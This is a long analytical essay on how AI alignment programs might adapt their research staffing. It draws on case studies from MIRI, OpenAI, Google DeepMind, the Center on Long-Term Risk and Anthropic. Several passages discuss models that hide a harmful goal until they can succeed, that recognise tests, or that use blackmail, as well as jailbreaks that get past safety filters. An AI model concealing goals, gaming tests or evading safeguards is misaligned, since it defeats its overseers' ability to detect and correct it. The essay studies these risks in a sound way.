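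Moving staff between lines of research may be the slowest part of the adaptive management cycle in alignment research, whereas in fisheries it was usually waiting for the fish to respond. If a researcher needs half a year to become useful on another line of research, labs will set about three new records in that time. A program can change which tools it tries after every release, but it can't move people that often without losing most of their work.

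Fast progress also makes plans outdated, because people base them on forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
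| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were higher than most people's. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasts assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

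Suppose a program had wanted to do a full review of line A when models neared 97% on FrontierMath, and had used Todd's forecast to set the date. It would have scheduled the review for around 2030, but models were already close to that score in September 2026. The program would have avoided this mistake by tying the review to the score instead of a date.

Some forecasts have been accurate or too optimistic, so the record does not justify assuming that all of them are too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's prediction for AI companies' revenue may also turn out too high. A program should plan for a wider range of dates, including much earlier ones, instead of just making every date earlier.

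### Learning from weaker systems

A fishery manager who allows too much fishing can usually close the fishery and let the stock recover. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, the failure that worries alignment researchers most, they might not get a second attempt. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that developers cannot wait for harms this severe to happen before deciding how to prevent them. Researchers therefore have to learn from weaker systems, and they disagree about how much they can learn that way.

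The case for relying on such evidence starts from what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. If computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually, general ability should not make large sudden jumps, so each new model should be only somewhat more capable than the last. If a safety method depends on an assumption that fails at higher levels of ability, researchers can discover this by testing the method on each model in turn. They need methods that work for the next few steps, not for every conceivable AI system. The argument depends on the size of each step, not the time between steps, so it could hold even if progress became very fast.

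Epoch AI's data fit this picture reasonably well. None of the 13 record models beat the previous record by more than about seven points.

Alignment research may not meet these conditions, because gradual changes in ability can produce sudden changes in behavior. A model that can tell when researchers are testing it may score only slightly higher than one that cannot. A model with a harmful goal might also have no reason to act on it until it was strong enough to succeed. Until then, it would behave like a safe model, so by Bayes' rule its good behavior would not change the probability that it was safe. In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", using methods they could develop only on systems too weak to be dangerous.

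Shah and colleagues accept part of this. They think a single jump from today's chatbots to AI that could replace all human economic activity would very likely bring a major unforeseen problem. They also expect supervision to get harder as AI systems further surpass their supervisors, and warn that automated research could leave very little time to react.

The disagreement affects how much the planted-goal test is worth. In the earlier example, a test that was right 80% of the time was worth 6.8. Suppose each result has a 90% chance of carrying over from one record model to the next, and that a result that does not carry over is no better than a coin toss. The test is then right about the next model 77% of the time and worth about 5.4. It is worth nothing as a guide to the model seven records later, which would arrive in about a year at the recent rate.

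Continuity is therefore a good reason to repeat the test on every new model, but it does not make old results reliable. The invented 90% may also be far too high for the step that matters most, from the last model that could not cause a catastrophe to the first that could. Line A has an advantage over line B here, because reading a model's internals might reveal a harmful goal before the model acts on it. Line A loses this advantage if H2 is true.

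### Who controls the pace

Adaptive management also needs a fair amount of control, which Johnson and Pine consider low when, for example, several decision makers have their own agendas. The 13 record models came from three companies. No alignment program decides when the next record model will appear, and a team inside one of these companies can at most influence its own employer.

Even the companies have limited control. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial delay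 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) modeled this proposal's effect on AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. At one new record every 53 days, 37 more days would give an alignment program less than one extra round of tests. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement.

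*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that would give alignment results some influence over the pace of AI development. Labs would adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. If line A's tools were part of the milestone and failed on the current model, the lab would have to hold back the next one. However, the commitment would be voluntary. The text-prediction measure also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on this measure alone.

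An alignment program can manage its own work adaptively even if it has little control over the field. The agency that sets duck hunting seasons cannot control how many ponds the rain will fill, but it adjusts the seasons to the number of ponds. An alignment program can likewise adjust its staffing to the capabilities of the newest models, as long as it does not expect its staffing decisions to determine what labs build.

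### Matching the method to the decision

Adaptive management suits decisions that a program makes often, can reverse within months, and can inform with tests on existing models. The split between lines A and B meets these conditions if the program can move people quickly enough. Choosing which tools to try on a new model and deciding whether to extend a small grant also meet them.

Robust planning is better than adaptive management for commitments that take years to produce results or depend on what other organizations do. For example, a program has to decide which skills to train people in, how much money to keep in reserve, and whether to seek access to models from several labs in case one withdraws it. It will get little useful feedback before making these decisions, so it should choose options that would work acceptably whether powerful models arrive in two years or fifteen. Robust planning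 also suits a funder's long grants, although the funder could manage a smaller pool of short grants adaptively.

Neither method is enough for deciding whether to release the first AI system that could cause irreversible harm. There is no series of similar releases to learn from, and a plan that works in most futures is inadequate if the others are catastrophic. London's planners can prepare several pathways because engineers know roughly how much water a flood wall can hold back, but nobody yet knows how capable an AI system can become before a given method of supervising it stops working.

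For such systems, Shah and colleagues propose safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An adaptive alignment program could provide some of that evidence, but someone with the authority to stop the release would still have to decide how much is enough. A single program also can't decide how fast the whole field should move, because changing the pace would require agreement among companies and governments that want different things.

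## How have alignment programs changed course so far?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, has the longest public record of changing course of any alignment program. It was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. This was an extreme form of double-loop learning, prompted by an argument rather than an experiment.

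From 2013, MIRI concentrated on "agent foundations," mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. It later started and dropped two other research programs, and then dropped agent foundations too.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In 2016 the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor presented a new agenda in a talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The aim was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out a large, useful task, such as curing cancer, without dangerous side effects. Taylor stated three assumptions: that future AI would resemble a more powerful version of existing machine-learning systems, that general AI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that building AI for specific tasks was a good idea that people could already work on. She wasn't confident that all three were true,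 but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

Few programs have stated a bet this clearly, but it is harder to tell what would have counted as success. One of the eight research directions was to build a classifier that detects when its training has not prepared it for a new case. The system keeps several models that fit the past data, and if their predictions for the new case differ by more than a set amount, it refers the case to a person. This provably works if the true model is in the system's set and the set is small or simple enough. Taylor pointed out that no set a system can hold will contain a true model of the real world, which is also a weakness of updating between H1 and H2. The team had early results under a milder assumption, that the system initially gives every possibility at least some fixed fraction of the probability that correct beliefs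 would give it.

MIRI predicted its own progress. Nate Soares, then its executive director, later scored each research area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) and compared the scores with those predictions. The table comes from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), with the research areas reworded in plainer language.

| Research area | 2015 predicted / achieved | 2016 predicted / achieved | 2017 predicted |
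|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about mathematics and the surrounding world | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 |
| Trusting smarter successors | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what people value | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 |

Most of the machine-learning agenda belonged to the last two areas, and both fell short of the prediction for 2016. This is weak evidence because the agenda was new that year, but it agrees with the explanation in MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) that the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than the institute's other research.

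Staff changes were another, simpler cause. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links a shift in research priorities to the arrival of four researchers and the departure of two, including Taylor, who led the agenda. The agenda had lasted about a year, and MIRI had set no measurable threshold for abandoning it. Outsiders can't tell whether its researchers left because the work had stalled or the work stopped because they left.

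Meanwhile, the evidence on Taylor's first two assumptions had shifted in the agenda's favor. In April 2017 MIRI's research staff thought general AI was moderately more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, and MIRI reasoned that if it arrived early, it would be more likely to resemble current machine learning. Dropping the agenda could still have been right, because a line of research can become less worthwhile even as its premises become more probable, if its researchers find that they can't make progress.

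The scores became less useful once the categories changed. In 2017 MIRI regrouped its research under four new headings, and in its 2018 review of that year it edited the old predictions to match. Neither of the two weak areas was still scored separately. The heading that now covered work on human values scored 4 for 2017, against a prediction of 1, but readers can no longer tell how the machine-learning agenda's part of that work did.

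### A search for new foundations

MIRI's larger bet in 2017 was a set of exploratory projects that it kept mostly private. Nearly all modern AI is trained by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the numbers in a network to improve its outputs. Soares and colleagues thought that a powerful system built this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that they hoped to find a different foundation, designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the result.

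They called their goal "deconfusion," meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Mathematicians in 1700, for example, were confused about infinity in a way that a student today need not be. This is a reasonable goal for basic research, but progress toward it is hard to monitor. Soares conceded that, for now, people would have to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. Staff had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but the update did not list them. They also kept most of their results secret, partly to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

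Increased funding helped MIRI expand its research. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total. About 42% of that came in cryptocurrency during a boom. The institute said the money allowed it to try new directions alongside its old ones. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

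In April 2017 MIRI planned to reassess the exploratory work that fall. It then expanded the work, and in late 2018 none of the staff expected the research to end soon. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, nearly four years after the project began, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed," in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

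Soares did not know whether the research had failed because MIRI carried it out poorly, because the subject was difficult or because the underlying theory was wrong. All three would have produced much the same disappointing results, so the failure gave little evidence of which was to blame. Another team might succeed with the same idea if the problem was poor execution, but nobody should try it if the theory was wrong. MIRI let some staff try to salvage the research while others moved to different experiments or left.

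The reason for stopping came fairly close to a decision trigger. Soares argued that alignment researchers are working to a deadline, so they should drop a project that moves too slowly in favor of one that might finish in time. This rule compares the speed of progress with the time left before general AI, but MIRI published no figure for either and does not seem to have fixed the comparison in advance.

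MIRI did not pull back from its 2017 projects for lack of money. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, and the institute decided against a formal fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors. A change in working habits may have contributed. When the pandemic closed the office, many researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they reported shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on questions that could change their plans. MIRI called pulling back from the 2017 projects the biggest change of direction to come out of this new way of working.

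### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In 2023 it decided to try to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood far more about it. It continued its research but made policy and public communication higher priorities. The plan would succeed if it led to an international agreement, which would be easy to recognize but might never come. MIRI's announcement of the plan included no intermediate results by which to judge it.

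MIRI attributes the change to two observations. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They were also surprised by how seriously the public took the danger. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* drew the magazine's highest traffic for a week, and when Malo Bourgon of MIRI attended a forum at the U.S. Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year. Such surprise is a reason to update even if nobody wrote the prediction down, but a well-received article is weak evidence that governments will halt a major industry.

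According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the new strategy coincided with Bourgon's move from chief operating officer to chief executive. But Soares and Yudkowsky had expressed their pessimism before the appointment, in 2020 and 2021. Their judgment was decisive, though not everyone at MIRI shared it. Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that the field most lacked technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies.

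A reader who commented on the announcement made a more basic objection. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Their failure would then be weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Physicists searched for the ether for decades because they took absolute rest for granted, and progress came suddenly once someone dropped the assumption. MIRI would presumably answer that there isn't time to wait for such a person. The two positions differ on how much time is left as well as on how hard alignment is. In a fall 2023 poll, most MIRI researchers expected general AI in under ten years.

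Other commenters discussed what would happen if alignment research made visible progress. One feared that MIRI would lose so much credibility that it could not switch to a different message. Another said they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. So people close to the decision knew which belief it depended on, but they did not agree on what evidence would overturn that belief or when they would look for it.

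MIRI ended the last of its old research in June 2024, ten years after publishing its agent foundations agenda. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process, and then the search for grants and jobs, had used up much of the research time in the first half of the year. Demski still had no funding in August. This is one person's experience, but the lost time is close to the half year of retraining assumed in the earlier example, and it did not lead to a new line of research.

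Funding seems to have followed the change rather than caused it. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. The late-2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million including matched donations, a little over half its target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Further large gifts helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves. MIRI has kept adjusting its work within the new strategy. For 2026, it planned to produce less new material and give more support to others warning their own audiences about superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). This is single-loop learning. A return to research would require changing the strategy itself, and donors who gave for the policy work might object.

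### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a program with a deadline and a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They believed that people can't reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so they planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining work.

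The plan combined elements of line A and line B. The team would train models with help from other AI systems that judged the models' work, and would search automatically for bad behavior and suspicious internals. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods caught them, much like the planted-goal test.

OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the date of the announcement. OpenAI defined a solution as one whose evidence and arguments convinced researchers in machine learning and safety, which is stricter than most definitions of success in this field because outsiders judge the result. But the announcement included no milestones for the first or second year.

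The team's first notable result, reported in December 2023, was encouraging. In the experiment, a weak model stood in for human supervisors and a stronger model for a future superintelligence. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The result gave no reason to stop the work, though the researchers did not regard it as a solution.

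OpenAI dissolved the team five months later, in May 2024, 10 months into a planned 48. Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike had said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute."

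The promise was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have supplied about 1% by May 2024 and still been on schedule. In practice, the team's share depended on a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, so over four years the team would have had to compete with the company's other priorities 16 times.

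Most sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never resumed work at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start, but in both accounts the cause was resources and leadership.

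Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike with a different view of safety research. They wanted rigorous testing of the models under development and a "very tight feedback loop," with less weight on theory about future systems. Shah and colleagues make a respectable argument for this approach, based on approximate continuity. The argument would be more convincing as the reason for the change if Altman and Brockman had pointed to something the team had tried that did not work, but they don't in Kahn's account of their reply.

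Transferring the staff did not keep their expertise at the company for long. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left by late August, including the cofounder John Schulman, though not all of them came from the Superalignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI broke up a second group, of seven people, in early 2026. That team's job was to promote the company's mission, not to do technical research, so its breakup is evidence more about how OpenAI reorganizes than about alignment agendas.

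### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up a favored method, the sparse autoencoder, because of a test, which makes this case the closest of these to adaptive management. The method also clearly belongs to line A. A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers that are rarely interpretable individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match a concept a person could recognize. The approach became popular in 2023, and in mid-2024 DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for others to use.

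The team then tested whether the dictionary helped with a practical task: detecting harmful user requests from a model's internals, including requests that used unfamiliar tricks to disguise their intent. If the dictionary's entries captured the model's real concepts, a detector built from them should keep working on inputs unlike those it had learned from. The baseline was a linear probe, a standard tool for years, which takes a weighted sum of the original numbers.

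In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results:

| Detector | Requests like the training examples | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original numbers | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One dictionary entry | Could not fit the training examples | n/a |
| About 20 dictionary entries | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoders on chat data, which was closer to the task, closed only about half of the gap. The team also ran a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original numbers, and that probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests. This suggested the autoencoder was losing information the detector needed.

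About eight months after the large release, the team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and look at other ways of understanding models, while still using the autoencoders where they helped. The same group carried on, so a change of leader doesn't explain the decision. Many other researchers were still adopting the method at the time.

The team had a hypothesis that could fail and a rival method for comparison. It does not appear to have set a score in advance at which it would move people to other work, but a simple baseline did better on the cases that mattered most, so the result was hard to dismiss. The test was also narrow. Researchers detecting harmful requests know what they are looking for and can collect labeled examples, but nobody can train a linear probe on examples of a hidden goal they haven't thought of. A program focused mainly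 on hidden goals could accept DeepMind's result and still keep some people working on sparse autoencoders, at least until someone tests the method on planted goals.

### Yearly plans at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, works to reduce the chance that AI causes suffering on a vast scale. It revises its plans every year, which at least gives it a regular opportunity to change course.

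In its *2025 Plans*, Center on Long-Term Risk aimed to be known by the end of that year as a leader in one area of research likely to matter for this kind of risk. It planned to put most of its effort into language-model experiments that outsiders could easily follow. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it narrowed the experiments to how AI models take on "personas," or characters, and planned to add one to three researchers for them in 2026. A second stream of work, on bargaining between AI systems, was to produce practical requests to AI companies.

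This second stream concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than they would have been otherwise. For example, two AI systems might arrange that any threat between them is directed at a harmless substitute target. They could bargain as before, but carrying out a threat would do less damage. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, expects that advanced AI systems will be better placed than people to implement such arrangements. For now, people can keep the option open. Early decision makers might make commitments that rule it out, or make them in an order that leaves the other side no reason to agree. DiGiovanni thinks both dangers are greater if AI companies ignore the subject and if AI systems are bad at reasoning about it.

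DiGiovanni took this reasoning from an agenda published in April 2026, so the plan for 2027 refines an existing bet. The account lists specific ways the work could fail. One is that AI systems may reason poorly about these arrangements, which researchers can test on each new model. The loss of the option would be much harder to monitor, since people might notice it only when it was too late to act. The 2025 goal had a different weakness, because a group can gain a good reputation for research that does nothing to reduce the risk.

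The center's executive director, Jesse Clifton, has also stepped down, as *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* announced. A commenter on the announcement had come to think that nobody knows whether work to reduce this kind of risk lowers or raises total suffering. If that is right, the center has no usable model linking its actions to outcomes, and no yearly review can fix that. The center could still learn whether a proposal persuaded a company, but not whether persuading the company was a good idea.

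### A goal with a test attached

An AI company can write down the test for a safety goal in advance, as Anthropic did for a narrower goal in February 2026. It committed to developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past an AI model's safeguards, in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the method had to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to report jailbreaks. A report would compare the two sets of findings. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

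The company built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and on October 6 declared the goal met. It then removed the goal from its list of current goals but left the original wording public, so anyone can check the claim against it. MIRI's readers could no longer make this kind of check once the research categories changed.

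Anthropic judged its own success, and it had chosen a problem with a ready standard of comparison. Alignment as a whole has no such standard, because no outside group's performance defines what it means to solve it. The goal also included no action for Anthropic to take if the automated system lost, so it was a target rather than a decision trigger.

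## How should an alignment program state its hypotheses?

Anthropic could check whether it had met its jailbreak goal because it had written down beforehand what success would look like. A program can also write down beforehand what it would expect to observe if the beliefs behind its staffing were true, but this is worth doing only for some beliefs. A hypothesis helps to divide staff between lines of research if someone takes a rival hypothesis seriously, the two predict different observations within the planning period, and the best division of staff depends on which is true.

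The claim that reading model internals is promising has no real rival, since hardly anyone would defend the opposite. The claim that a model is hiding a harmful goal until it can succeed does have a rival, that the model has no such goal. But both predict that the model will behave well for now. On the North West Shelf, it was not worth finding out which of three fish models was true, because the same policy was best under all three.

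A small change to a test is sometimes enough to separate two hypotheses. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an AI system trained on a video game called CoinRun, in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, the system collected the coin about 95% of the time. It might have learned to get the coin or just to run to the right, and more testing on the same levels could not show which. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the system ran past it to the right-hand wall.

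### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and what the company would do in each.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient | Help make AI useful sooner, and perhaps advise policymakers on its wider effects |
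| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Identify the risks, and develop and spread safe training methods |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and sound the alarm |

These hypotheses conflict and call for very different work, but their predictions are much weaker. Anthropic warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. It therefore wants to assume that it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise, but it does not say what would be sufficient. The clearest sign of a pessimistic scenario it names is the failure of its own safety techniques, but research can also fail because people carried it out badly, as MIRI's experience showed.

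The most useful distinction for staffing is within the intermediate scenario. If the problem is "medium-easy," Anthropic expects to make a lot of progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. If it is "medium-hard," the best approach may be to understand models' internals. This distinction is close to the choice between lines B and A, and researchers can start using existing models to test which case holds.

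Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo program, P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) and impossible. The marks don't all measure the same kind of difficulty. Apollo needed an enormous amount of engineering, while P versus NP probably needs an idea that hiring more engineers wouldn't produce. A funder who believes alignment is like Apollo should expand the field quickly, while one who believes it is like P versus NP should look for researchers with unusual approaches.

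### What Hubinger thought the evidence showed

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, used Olah's scale to assess how hard alignment is. Hubinger thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned." If all that remained were to train away detectable bad behavior, alignment would be no harder than building the steam engine, and Hubinger would expect to succeed. But little of the evidence so far rules out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program.

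Part of the reason is that people can still supervise today's models by reading what they do, and nobody has yet had to supervise a system whose work is too complex to check. The other part is about whether models behave well for the right reasons. In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways that training could produce a harmful goal and gave the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Source of the harmful goal | Chance given in early 2024 | Evidence by November 2025 |
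|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Much larger models still showed no goals of their own, so Hubinger lowered the chance to 1–5% |
| Later training that brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | This had happened, but the bad behavior was easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers had done little training of this kind |

Because Hubinger wrote the numbers down, readers can see that two years of mostly good news bore on only the smallest of the three.

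Hubinger expects the harmful characters that models play to become harder to detect. So far, misaligned models have tended to state their bad reasons openly in their written reasoning, and some have behaved like villains in fiction, for example by using blackmail. A more capable model could play a subtler character, and models are already getting better at recognizing tests.

Hubinger worries more about long tasks. For example, training an AI system to run a business profitably for years would reward it for gaining money and influence. Enough of this training might produce a system that plans consistently toward lasting goals. Such a system would have a reason to appear aligned, because its developers would then leave those goals alone. Training that rewards only results would then not correct those goals.

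If this is right, researchers cannot settle the question in time by waiting to see whether ordinary models behave well or badly. Hubinger proposes deliberately creating the problem in a model that researchers can study, as biologists study fruit flies, starting with training on long tasks. Researchers could then run the test within the planning period, which is also the purpose of planting hidden goals.

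### Same evidence, different conclusions

Others drew more hopeful conclusions from similar evidence. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, says a worried internal memo he wrote in 2025 "didn't age well." Anthropic uses one AI system to try to provoke bad behavior in a model and another to judge the result. By this measure, its September 2025 model was much better aligned than those from May, and its November model was better still. Leike was more optimistic than ever, but agreed with Hubinger that the work was still "on easy mode" because people could understand what the models were doing. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

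David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, went much further. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Dalrymple cut the estimated chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. It is hard to say who updated correctly, because neither "alignment is hard" nor "alignment is easy" specifies how likely the 2025 results would be if it were true.

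Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because current methods seemed good enough. In a comment on Hubinger's essay, Garriga-Alonso made this optimism easier to challenge by listing claims that would count against it if they proved false. One was that each aligned model will help people align the next with less and less effort. Hubinger replied that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to find alignment problems, and Garriga-Alonso accepted that this should reduce confidence in the optimistic view.

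Another claim was that the improvement from one model to the next will stay roughly constant. Hubinger thought the improvement was getting larger, and pointed to revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, both of which had grown exponentially. Another commenter answered that Epoch AI's index had risen in a straight line. All of these measurements can be correct, so the two sides would have to agree on which one reflects how hard the next model is to supervise before any result could settle the disagreement.

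Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, Hubinger still considered current models low-risk, but was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. An estimate like this can be a good reason to have an alignment program, but it can't help the program decide how to divide 20 people between line A and line B, because it favors neither.

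### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah and colleagues list five assumptions about how AI will develop and explain how each shapes their research. They say outright what would falsify the first. The other entries in the last column below follow from their arguments.

| Assumption | Consequence for research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way | Work on safety methods that fit current training | Progress stalls, or a different approach takes over |
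| AI will not stop improving at human level | Use AI to help supervise AI | Abilities level off near those of the best people |
| Very capable AI may arrive by 2030 | Prefer methods that developers can apply at short notice | Nothing before 2030 |
| AI may speed up its own development | Use AI to speed up safety research too | Each improvement in AI leads to a smaller one |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow | Test safety methods on each new model | One new model suddenly masters many unrelated tasks |

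Listing what would follow if each assumption failed shows which failures matter. If AI progress stalls, much of DeepMind's safety research will lose its relevance, but most of the danger it addresses will also recede. If a different way of building AI takes over, the danger will remain but many of the plans will no longer fit, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. A program with the same assumption should therefore watch more closely for a new way of building AI than for a slowdown.

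The assumption that something *may* happen by 2030 is a reason to prepare for a range of dates, as in robust planning. No result next year could refute it.

The assumption about acceleration also contains a "may," but researchers can connect it to a measurement. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of how strongly software improves in response to research effort. In a simple model where AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power, progress keeps accelerating if this value is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 remains possible. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it overstates acceleration.

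Shah and colleagues' approach allows for sudden improvements, provided they are not too large, frequent or general. A jump is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. A jump on one narrow task is less worrying, because the model's other weaknesses will still limit what it can do. A program could make the assumption that jumps stay within these limits testable by choosing ten groups of tasks and predicting that no new model will score above 90% on more than one group where its predecessor scored below 10%.

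They also explain why they have postponed work on some dangers. For example, a model's goals might change as it learns new ideas during use. They set this danger aside because current models were not good enough at learning this way, and they recommend tracking this ability so that researchers notice when the danger becomes more plausible. They also propose stress-testing the assumptions in an alignment plan by having a separate team try to prove them false. This is more active than watching for signposts, as in assumption-based planning.

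### H1 and H2 in testable form

Nobody could finish testing H1 as first stated, because there will always be a later model. H1 also doesn't define what it means for current methods to "work," or how much the researchers may change them before they count as new.

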